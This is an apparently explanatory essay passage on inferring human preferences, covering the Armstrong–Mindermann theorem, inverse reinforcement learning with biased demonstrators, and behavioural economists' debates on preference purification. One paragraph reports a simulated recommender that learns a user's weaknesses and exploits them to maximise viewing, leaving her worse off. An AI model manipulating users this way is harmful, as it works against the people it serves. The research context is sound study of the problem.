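Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity has another problem. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* treats that function's negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so a person with planner *p* and reward function *R* behaves exactly like someone with both reversed. Describing the second person takes roughly two extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can at best rank the right reward function and its exact reverse almost equally.

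The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry. If we multiply every score by −1 and suppose that raters favour the lower-scoring answer, the probability of each vote stays the same. Designers rule this out by assuming that raters tend to choose what they like, which is a very safe assumption but can't be confirmed from the votes.

One objection to the proof is that program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct pair is written "0" and all other pairs are extremely long. The proof excludes such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as adding a minus sign or picking the highest score, have short programs. This condition is open to dispute because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But a designer who chose a language because it made the correct pair short would already have to know the correct pair.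 Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

### Normative assumptions and Hume

What the observer lacks is a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what she values, or about what counts as an error on her part, that observation of her behaviour can't supply. In terms of probability, the support that her behaviour gives to a reward function depends on

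$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and *P*(*p*), the probability of each planner before anyone looks, has to come from somewhere else.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further premise. Here her behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because what a person wants looks like a fact about her, and other hidden facts, such as her beliefs, also can't be inferred from behaviour without assumptions. It fits better once an assistant acts on *R*. Calling the cake a lapse then implies that the assistant should put her health before her appetite, and no record of her lunches can establish that. Economists also make a value judgement when they class some purchases as mistakes.

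### Building in a known bias

In practice, researchers consider only planners with biases that psychologists have documented, and look for the reward function that best explains the behaviour given those biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first days of a delay and slowly after that. If a delay of *d* days divides value by 1 + *d*, then $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. A month ahead, she prefers the $110, because $110 after 31 days is worth about $3.44 and $100 after 30 days only $3.23. She therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, then abandons the plan when the $100 becomes available.

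In one simulation, a diner chooses between a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. If she doesn't foresee her own weakness, she takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. If she does foresee it, she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that allowed for this weakness was given three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café, and it put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A model that didn't allow for it inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

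As a check, Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split. Human judgment was the only standard available, and the team calls finding an alternative a priority for later work.

This method avoids the theorem's conclusion by allowing only a few kinds of planner. It also defines the diner's preferences as her utility before discounting, so it counts the pull of a nearby doughnut as a distortion. Someone who thinks the pleasure of the moment matters most could accept every equation and still say that the diner's mistake was taking the detour.

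### Learning the biases from data

Any list of biases will leave some out, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn both a demonstrator's rewards and her planner, the process that turns those rewards into actions. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce her behaviour.

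They also needed assumptions to do this. They first assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out many strange planners, but it doesn't distinguish someone who maximises *R* in every task from someone who minimises −*R* in every task. So they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the designer already knows what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks.

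The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an ideal planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards:

| What the method assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| True rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Demonstrator close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Demonstrator noisy but unbiased | 79.7% |
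| Demonstrator perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Same planner across tasks, nothing more | 2.6% |

The two learning methods at the top beat the fixed models, but the last row matters more here. The method in that row used the same network and number of demonstrations as the one in the second row, but skipped the initial training that tilted the network towards optimal planning. Without that one assumption, the inferred rewards were nearly useless.

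Flexibility also made the learned planners less accurate when the demonstrator really was optimal. They scored about 87%, while an exact model of her planning scored 98.1%. But the same model scored only 8.7% when the demonstrator chose noisily. Shah and colleagues could calculate these scores only because they had written the agents' rewards themselves, whereas nobody has a real person's true values to check against.

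A bias can even help an observer infer a person's preferences, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more, which reveals her preference.

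### How much the right planner would reveal

Suppose a designer has somehow found the right planner. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would still be uncertain with unlimited data. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If each situation gets a bonus Φ on entry that the person gives back on leaving, the reward function becomes

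$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the situation before the action *a*, *s′* is the situation after it, and γ is the rate at which she discounts the future. The best course of action stays the same, so an assistant that learns *R′* in place of *R* does no damage. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit for a standard model of noisy choice.

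Other ambiguity causes errors when circumstances change. Suppose the café serves a cake of the day, chocolate on half the days and lemon on the other half, and the diner has to order before she knows which it is. Her orders reveal at most the average value of the two, say 1. Chocolate could be worth 2 to her and lemon 0, or the other way round. If the café switches to lemon nine days out of ten, the average falls to 0.2 if she prefers chocolate and rises to 1.8 if she prefers lemon. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned rewards can be almost anything wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Their result assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, as they do here on the flavour.

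In theory, comparisons reveal much more. If raters compare stretches of behaviour of any length, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlimited votes determine the reward of everything that can happen. But most of this precision comes from the assumption about errors. Under the model, a 73% share of the votes corresponds to a specific difference in reward between two options, whereas raters who never erred would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues accept that people rarely fit such models perfectly.

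The planner may also have to be exactly right. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods that assume perfect rationality tolerate no departure from it, while those that assume noisy rationality tolerate many kinds. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that the noisy model still works despite any error about how noisy the person is. But for a wide class of models, any error in the assumed discount rate removes the guarantee that the learned rewards are close to the true ones. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally reveals too little to identify the best policy for them. These are worst-case results, so a method can still do well on a particular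 person. But they give less reason to expect that a roughly correct model of temptation will give roughly correct values.

Economic research gives mixed answers. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) shows that if people's preferences can affect which options they face, as when cake lovers seek out cake shops, a population of perfectly rational choosers can account for any pattern of choices. An analyst then couldn't detect irrationality in the data even if it were everywhere. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that several theories of limited rationality are also indistinguishable from rational choice. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that people ration their attention optimally. In the simplest version of that model, choices reveal part of people's utility even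 when their beliefs are wrong and the economist doesn't know what they believe. The rest of their utility is harder to recover without knowing those beliefs, but once the economist knows all of it, the choices reveal the beliefs too. These results depend on the theory of attention being true.

### Borrowing the assumptions people already make

People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Armstrong's blog post *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes extracting these assumptions and giving them to the AI system, and calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

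Armstrong gives the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. Readers had objected that we could tell which from her behaviour elsewhere, such as how she responds when Bob flirts or what she confides to her closest friends. Armstrong answers that these clues work only because we already model other people in narrow and similar ways. An Alice who wants Bob could act like a money-seeker in every situation, but she wouldn't fit our idea of a human being.

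A commenter on the post objected that the rules people use to read each other are no easier to identify than the preferences themselves, because those rules are also inside the brain and show only through behaviour. Armstrong agreed, but said neither problem is insoluble, because an observer could look inside the brain. Two programs can make identical poker decisions, one by estimating the strength of Alice's cards and the other by reading Bob's confidence, and an observer could tell them apart by inspecting their code. For people, he suggested looking for the mental models in which a person labels outcomes as better or worse.

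This gets round the theorem, which concerns behaviour alone, but it needs new assumptions about which parts of a brain count as a person's own preferences. The commenter pointed out that someone who imagines another person's point of view also has that person's likes and dislikes in her head. Neuroscience is also a long way from reading preferences in the brain, and Armstrong himself put his appeal to it mainly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum.

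Shared assumptions also help least in the cases where they are most needed. Nearly everyone can tell that a red-faced man shouting insults is angry, an example from *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022), but even a person's friends may disagree about whether her daily cake is a pleasure or a weakness. Gorman and Armstrong also count rules for settling such conflicts as normative assumptions, such as the rule that moral values outrank tastes. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, and expect developers to add assumptions by trial and error.

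They also warn that a system that learns people's biases can exploit them. In their simulation, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos a day for a user. Five numbers describe her preferences, and five more describe her weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that knew all ten numbers and was designed only to maximize viewing got her to finish 77% of its videos, but left her worse off than if she had done something else. One that chose the video closest to her preferences left her better off, though she finished only 46%. The result was partly built into the simulation, which assumed that tricks held her attention but had no value to her. It also assumed which features were tricks. A viewer who loves suspense would count cliffhangers among her preferences, and her viewing record couldn't show whether she or the simulation's designers were right.

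### Testing the user instead of watching her

Users can also misjudge the outcomes of their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who chooses repeatedly between options that each succeed at some unknown rate. Suppose one option is a café that serves her a good meal 40% of the time. She recognises every good meal but mistakes half the bad ones for good, so 70% of the meals seem good to her (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). An unbiased user whose café really does serve good meals 70% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, if both users start from the same beliefs and choose in the same way. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than chance at telling them apart, however long he watches.

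As a remedy, Biechy and colleagues propose that the observer make the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. Confirmation bias makes a person discount bad results more heavily the surer she is of her favourite, so a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. If the user was confident enough to begin with, the observer can tell which kind she is as reliably as he likes by making the run of failures long enough.

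The test can't detect every bias. A user who always notices failures but sometimes overlooks successes reacts to a run of failures just as an unbiased user would. The observer also has to know which two kinds of user he is choosing between, and the set-up defines the real success rate as the truth that the user gets wrong, so the normative assumption is made before the test begins. An assistant that tried this on people would have to give them bad results on purpose, though the team also describes a gentler version that never overrides the user's choices.

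### Whose assumption does it have to be?

The theorem proves that behaviour alone doesn't determine values, so inferring them requires another input. It doesn't prove that this input must be the designer's own opinion. The diner could supply it by marking which of her lunches she regrets and asking the assistant to go by that. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes this exception explicit. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive of a person's life but require different actions, any procedure based on the archive alone is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A longer archive doesn't help, but a reliable declaration of the person's preferences would.

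The reliability of her declaration is itself an assumption, because declaring what she wants is also behaviour, and the theorem allows a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. A designer who takes her at her word assumes only that she reports her wants fairly accurately, and lets her say whether she wants cake.

Even given the theorem, some normative assumptions are more doubtful than others. Preference learning has to assume that raters don't systematically choose the answers they like least, and nobody seriously disputes this. The assumption that a vote for the flattering answer is a mistake is much more contentious, because some raters may have wanted the compliment.

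## Who decides which choices are mistakes?

Economists argued about which choices are mistakes long before anyone trained an AI system on ratings. Standard welfare economics assumes that people choose consistently and counts a person as better off when she gets what she would choose, so economists don't have to decide what is good for her. But experiments show that people's choices also depend on details that seem to have nothing to do with their interests, such as where a dish stands on a counter.

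Many behavioural economists respond by treating some of these choices as errors. They try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned without error, and measure her welfare by that hypothetical choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In this section, a person's true preference means the one purification is supposed to uncover.

### The cafeteria director

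The best-known example is a cafeteria that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in a 2003 paper and again in their book *Nudge* (2008). The cafeteria's director notices that customers tend to take whatever she displays most prominently. She could arrange the food so that they choose what she thinks is best for them, or she could try to give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler argue that the second policy is incoherent, because what customers choose depends on how she arranges the food. They conclude that she should aim for what is best for them. They call this libertarian paternalism, because the director steers people for their own good but takes nothing off the menu.

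To keep the director from imposing her own tastes, Sunstein and Thaler add that the aim is to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". She can't infer these judgments from what customers buy, because their purchases depend on the display. Sunstein and Thaler therefore describe bad decisions as those a person wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The director has to work out what each customer would choose under those conditions, then arrange the counter accordingly.

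A parent who rations a two-year-old's chocolate is a paternalist too, but she needn't think the child is making a mistake, because the child really does enjoy chocolate. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use this contrast to explain why the idea of a mistake matters so much. Calling a choice a mistake lets the director present herself as helping customers get what they already want.

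They also found a gap in the argument. Sunstein and Thaler begin with customers whose preference between cake and fruit depends on the display, but then assume that an error-free version of each customer would have a settled preference. Sunstein and Thaler never defend this assumption. If the error-free customer's choice also changed with the display, the director would have no settled preference to satisfy.

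### Two prices for the same mug

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a range of prices. They gave other students, the choosers, no mug and asked whether they would rather have a mug or the money at each price. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. The usual explanation is that sellers think about losing the mug, and people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

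No student contradicted herself, because each took part in only one version. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the gap very probably comes from the wording. A preference that more than doubles because of such a detail is hard to defend. Still, Infante and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) found a similar problem with snacks. They asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and the researchers varied the delivery time separately. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon picked unhealthy snacks more often. Their hunger when choosing is a poor guide to their hunger a week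 later, so some of these choices seem to be mistakes. But we can't conclude from this whether they should eat the apple or the Mars bar.

People sometimes reverse their own choices. *Which choices merit deference* describes Norah, who chooses an apple a week in advance but a Snickers bar when the day comes. The early choice could be her considered judgment and the later one a lapse, or she may not have known what she felt like eating until that day. Asking her which choice made her happier may not settle the question, since people's judgments of their own happiness depend partly on what they are paying attention to when asked.

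Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest supplier because the tariffs are complicated. We can safely assume that a customer would rather pay less for the same electricity, and anyone can check which bill is lower. Similarly, a rater who wants accurate answers has made a mistake if she votes for one with a wrong date. There is no similar way to check whether someone has ranked an apple and a Mars bar correctly.

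### Would a perfect reasoner ignore the display?

Purification assumes that a person has an underlying preference ranking even when nobody can observe it. Infante and colleagues say that this treats a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell causes errors in attention, calculation and self-control. Economists don't literally believe this, but Infante and colleagues argue that purification works only if people behave as though it were true.

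To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, and he knows everything ever published. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice in the cafeteria reveals what Joe truly prefers.

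SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He still has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and the facts he knows may not settle that. He also feels the same inclination as Joe towards whatever is at the front of the display. If his reasoning leaves the decision open, Infante and colleagues can't see what principle of sound reasoning he would break by following that inclination. His choices could then depend on the display just as Joe's do.

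If a fully rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, arbitrarily if necessary. The director couldn't know which ranking he would make up, and there would be little reason to call it Joe's.

The psychological evidence doesn't support the idea of an inner agent either. Customers' attention to each feature of the food explains why they choose cake when it is at the front, and equally well why they choose fruit when the positions change. Labelling one of these patterns of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. Kahneman had already objected in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

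One theory holds that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, reflective one. The slow system probably evolved later and supports the fast one when the fast one runs into difficulty. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect the slow system to produce a complete set of preferences by itself, which counts against identifying it with the inner agent, as defenders could.

### Correcting choices between gambles

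Some economists have tried to purify preferences with an explicit formula. A puzzle devised by Maurice Allais shows how this works. It involves two separate choices:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain | Gamble 2: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | Gamble 3: 11% chance of $500,000 | Gamble 4: 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

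Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. Let *u* be the utility of $500,000 and *v* the utility of $2,500,000, with nothing worth 0. The two preferences then require

$$u > 0.10v + 0.89u \;\Rightarrow\; 0.11u > 0.10v \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10v > 0.11u$$

which can't both be true. But the theory would accept either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4, so it leaves open which preference the person should change.

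The statistician Leonard Savage had defended the theory's axioms as principles of rationality, but he made the pair of choices they rule out. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that only 11 tickets affected the decision in each situation. For those tickets, both decisions were between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure money, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they note that he relied on a third intuition to choose between the first two. Nothing shows that someone else who reflected on the gambles would have to reach the same conclusion.

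Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker (2001) proposed a way to make such corrections for someone who can't reflect for herself. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical medical risks. The doctor fits prospect theory to her answers, which allows for people giving probabilities too much or too little weight and feeling losses more than gains. He then replaces her estimated weights with the ones that expected utility theory requires, and acts on the corrected preferences.

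Suppose we applied this to someone who made Allais's choices, and the fitted model put *v* at 1.2 times *u*. After the correction, Gamble 4 is worth 0.12*u* and Gamble 3 only 0.11*u*, so her purified preferences favor the riskier gamble in both situations. On this account, her mistake was taking the certain $500,000, whereas Savage had concluded that his own mistake was in the other situation.

Infante and colleagues ask where the supposed reasoning error occurred. The respondents were told all the probabilities and, if asked, would presumably say that the chance of winning nothing in Gamble 2 was 1%. They chose as if they had misjudged the odds, but this doesn't show that they did.

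Bleichrodt and his co-authors admit that the existence of true preferences is controversial, and they sometimes defend their method simply as the best available when a decision has to be made with poor data. Infante and colleagues do not object to that use of the method. They call it regularisation, which means adjusting inconsistent data to fit a model without claiming that the patient held the resulting preferences all along. A reward model can be understood in the same way. It turns inconsistent votes into one consistent set of scores, which can be useful for training even if no rater had the preferences those scores represent.

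### Joe's regrets

Hausman replied that economists can identify some mistakes without believing in an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can then say that Joe would prefer fruit if he were free of error, because health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Hausman also claims less for purified preferences than many economists do. He thinks they are useful evidence of what is good for a person, but that her welfare does not consist in satisfying them.

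Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by describing Joe in more detail. He cares about his health and his waistline, but he also cares about small pleasures and thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. At the counter, these considerations favour cake. In front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry, they favour fruit, and he regrets the cake. But if he had left his money at home, he might have regretted at the counter that he had to settle for the cheaper fruit. Hausman's argument requires Joe's judgement at the mirror to have more authority than his judgement at the counter.

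Infante and colleagues argue that if we asked Joe which of these settings shows his true self, his answer might also depend on where he was when we asked. Hausman's suggestion that an experimenter present the options without bias doesn't solve the problem either, because the preference reversals between choosing and pricing gambles, described earlier, arise even though neither question is obviously biased.

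This is a good answer for the Joe they describe, but it depends on his mixed feelings. Someone who says before, during and after every binge that she wishes she could stop is a different case. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two competing selves may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. So the dispute is partly about how many everyday choices resemble addiction.

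*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) suggests another way to identify what Joe wants, from the values he is committed to and the plans he has made. It concedes that this won't work for every choice, but argues that it does work in the cafeteria case. If Joe has resolved to eat fruit, the resolution is evidence of what he wants. But if he values spontaneity, he still has to decide whether to keep that resolution at today's lunch.

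A later defence of purification avoids these questions about psychology by relying only on whether a person's attitudes fit together, which philosophers call structural rationality. It defines a person's purified preferences as those of a hypothetical version of her whose attitudes are consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. How she would have arrived at them doesn't matter, so nobody has to assume an inner agent who reasons correctly.

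Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to him, but he still intends to choose cake. These attitudes conflict. If he intended to choose fruit instead, he would be consistent, and his purified preference would be for fruit. But he would be just as consistent if he kept the intention to choose cake and gave up the intention to stay healthy. Each option changes only one intention, so neither is obviously closer to the actual Joe.

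Defenders can break the tie with the common belief that health is generally good for people. They add that this belief would count for less against someone whose attitudes were already consistent and who still preferred cake. This is reasonable, but it breaks the tie with a general view about welfare rather than Joe's own judgment. Defenders also need a way to measure how close two sets of attitudes are, and to decide whether giving up a lifelong value is a larger change than giving up a slice of cake.

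In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) counts the inner-agent objection among the most influential objections to these theories but argues that it doesn't refute them.

### Counting only choices that never reverse

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2007, 2009) proposed a more cautious way to infer welfare from choices. They separate the objects a person chooses between, such as cake and fruit, from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the display, which affect her choice but which the analyst regards as irrelevant to her welfare. One object is better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If *C*(*A*, *d*) is the set of objects she is willing to choose from menu *A* under conditions *d*, then

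$$x \text{ is better than } y \iff y \notin C(A,d) \text{ for every } (A,d) \text{ with } x,y \in A$$

Suppose a person values the mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. Under either wording, she takes the mug over $2 and takes $10 over the mug, so the rule counts the mug as better for her than $2 and worse than $10. For any amount between $3.12 and $7.12, such as $5, she keeps the mug as a seller but takes the cash as a chooser, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

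The rule therefore can't help the cafeteria director with Joe. If moving the cake changes his choice, then he sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Nudges work by changing the ancillary conditions, so whenever a nudge can reverse someone's choice between two options, the rule doesn't determine which one to nudge them towards. Bernheim and Rangel advise economists "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

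They also suggest reducing the ambiguity by discarding as suspect any choices made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her intentions. In the snack experiment, an analyst might discard the late-afternoon choices because hunger made the Mars bar too vivid, and the remaining choices would favour the apple. But the analyst could also discard the choices made just after lunch, because people who have just eaten find it hard to imagine being hungry, and the remaining choices would then favour the Mars bar. Both exclusions have some psychological support, and the analyst can't tell from the workers' choices which one to make.

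In 2016 Bernheim offered a stricter test, under which a choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information she had, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Someone who buys more expensive electricity because she misread the tariff has made a mistake by this test. A hungry worker who picks a Mars bar has not, because he understands what he is choosing. A rater who votes for a flattering answer because the praise led her to misread its content has made a mistake, but one who read it correctly and liked the compliment has not.

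Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that this version survives the criticism of the inner agent. She agrees that most forms of purification don't, because they face a dilemma. If true preferences are actual states of a person's mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against her own better judgment. This is implausible for people who make Allais's choices, since they don't seem weak-willed. If true preferences are only what a person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with her. For example, she might not want to read if she already knew everything published, but we can't infer from this whether reading is good for her now.

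Thoma avoids the problem by starting from desires rather than preferences. Joe wants to be healthy and to enjoy his food, and he forms a preference between cake and fruit only when he has to choose. These desires can be too vague to determine a single correct trade-off, so he may weigh them differently on different days without making a mistake. When he chooses the same thing in every context, his desires probably favour it. When his choices vary, there may be no fact about whether cake or fruit is better for him, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule is right to leave the question open.

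This also makes clear what it means to correct people by their own standards. If Joe wants to be healthy and buys a muffin because he wrongly believes it contains no sugar, he has chosen the wrong means to his own end. But Thoma doubts that economists can respect people's judgment about ends without also respecting their judgment about means. If economists don't correct people who are wrong about what is good for them, they need a reason to correct people who are wrong about how to get it.

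### Stable preferences or sovereign consumers

The disagreement between these approaches is easier to see once their premises are written down. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, identified four of them. They refined the definitions in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), which the journal *Economics and Philosophy* first published online in 2025. Here is how the premises apply to Joe:

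| Premise | Meaning | Joe, cake and fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | One option is better than another only if he would choose it in at least one context, and is certainly better if he chooses it in every context | Either could be better, because he sometimes chooses each |
| Choice context-independence | His choices are the same in every context | False, because the display changes them |
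| Normative context-independence | What is better for him is the same in every context | One ranking holds, wherever the cake stands |
| Consumer sovereignty | What he chooses in a context is what is better for him there | The option at the front is better |

If Joe's choices never changed, there would be nothing to argue about. Normative individualism would rank whatever he always chose higher, and both of the last two premises would follow. Once his choices do change, the last two premises contradict each other. Write *C*<sub>γ</sub> for his choices in context γ and ≻<sub>γ</sub> for what is better for him there. Consumer sovereignty makes the two equal in every context, so for two contexts in which he chooses differently,

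$$\succ_{\gamma} \;=\; C_{\gamma} \;\neq\; C_{\gamma'} \;=\; \succ_{\gamma'}$$

and what is better for him has changed with the context. An economist therefore has to give up one premise or the other, unless she follows Bernheim and Rangel and leaves such cases undecided. Purification gives up consumer sovereignty.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev subtitled the 2022 version "an impossibility result", but they concluded only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices "might be impossible". The caution is warranted, because Joe could still have a stable true preference despite the contradiction. But the contradiction does show that an economist who assumes he has one needs some justification other than Joe's choices. The assumption is thus normative, like those that Armstrong and Mindermann found in preference inference.

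Even normative individualism, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev consider arguably the most desirable of these values, is open to question. It would rule out the strange explanation that a woman who orders cake at every lunch is trying to avoid it. But it would also imply that an addict who has never managed to refuse a drug is better off taking it, however much she wants to stop.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also show that the theorist makes a value judgement earlier, when she decides what counts as context. They imagine a voter deciding whether to support a politician called Smith. Smith's centrist programme and his visibility on social media influence the vote, but the voter doesn't realise that the visibility matters or that Smith's team has inflated it. The theorist considers the programme and the manipulation relevant to the decision, but not the visibility. She defines context as whatever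 influences the choice without being relevant to it, which here is the visibility. But the voter might regard the manipulation as acceptable campaigning. If so, a "corrected" vote against Smith would reflect the theorist's opinion of such tactics, not the voter's.

Kahneman once proposed measuring welfare by adding up a person's pleasure and pain from moment to moment, and supported policies that improved the total even if people didn't describe themselves as happier. He later gave more weight to how people judge their lives in retrospect. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross estimate people's attitudes to risk in laboratory tasks, where fewer distractions should influence them, and use the estimates to judge choices such as buying insurance. They see the economist as a consultant whose client has agreed to the arrangement, so the client at least has a say in who corrects him. Robert Sugden keeps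 consumer sovereignty and wants economists to expand people's opportunities instead of judging their choices.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev look for a middle position they call consumer autonomy, a weaker form of consumer sovereignty meant to let economists recognise errors without deciding in advance what is good for people. They don't think any simple test can identify when people's choices should stand, so they want economists to state their values openly and work harder to explain what an error is.

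### How people correct others

Whether purification respects people's own judgments also depends on who carries it out. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels ran an experiment in which some participants, the choice architects, decided which options other participants, the choosers, would have. The options were payments at different dates, such as a smaller amount early or a larger amount later. The architects could also give advice, but they often removed the impatient options anyway, believing this was good for the choosers.

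The architects removed impatient options even when every payment lay in the future. The usual argument for such interventions, that immediately available money tempts people to act against their own plans, did not apply in those cases. Removing the options went against common standards in behavioural welfare economics, under which there was no clear mistake to correct.

Ambuehl and his co-authors compared two explanations. The architects might have removed options that they wished they could resist themselves, or they might have been trying to make other people live up to the architects' own ideals. The results fitted the second explanation, which the researchers call ideals-projective paternalism. Participants' decisions in the laboratory also predicted their support for real paternalistic policies.

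The experiments concern payments over time, and the architects were not professional policymakers, who may be more careful. But the architects sincerely believed that they were helping, so people's confidence that they are serving someone else's interests is weak evidence that they are. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suspect that economists do something similar. They think that when research on choices over time assumes people would prefer to be more patient than they are, as much of it does, the assumption probably reflects the theorists' own preferences.

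## Would a better-informed version of a person settle what she really wants?

The choice architects in that experiment replaced the choosers' ideals with their own. Many philosophers have looked for a standard that would prevent this, and a popular candidate is what the person herself would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. In this section, "true preference" means this idealised preference.

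### Harsanyi, Brandt and the dehydrated traveller

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Manifest preferences are those her behaviour reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought that only a person's own wants can determine what is good for her, so that saying she wants something bad for her can only mean that her present wants conflict with her own preferences at some deeper level.

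The philosopher Richard Brandt turned this idea into a procedure. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant information to mind, without anyone praising, blaming or persuading her. For example, someone who dreads all dogs because one bit her as a child might lose the dread after dwelling on how few dogs bite. If so, Brandt would call the dread irrational.

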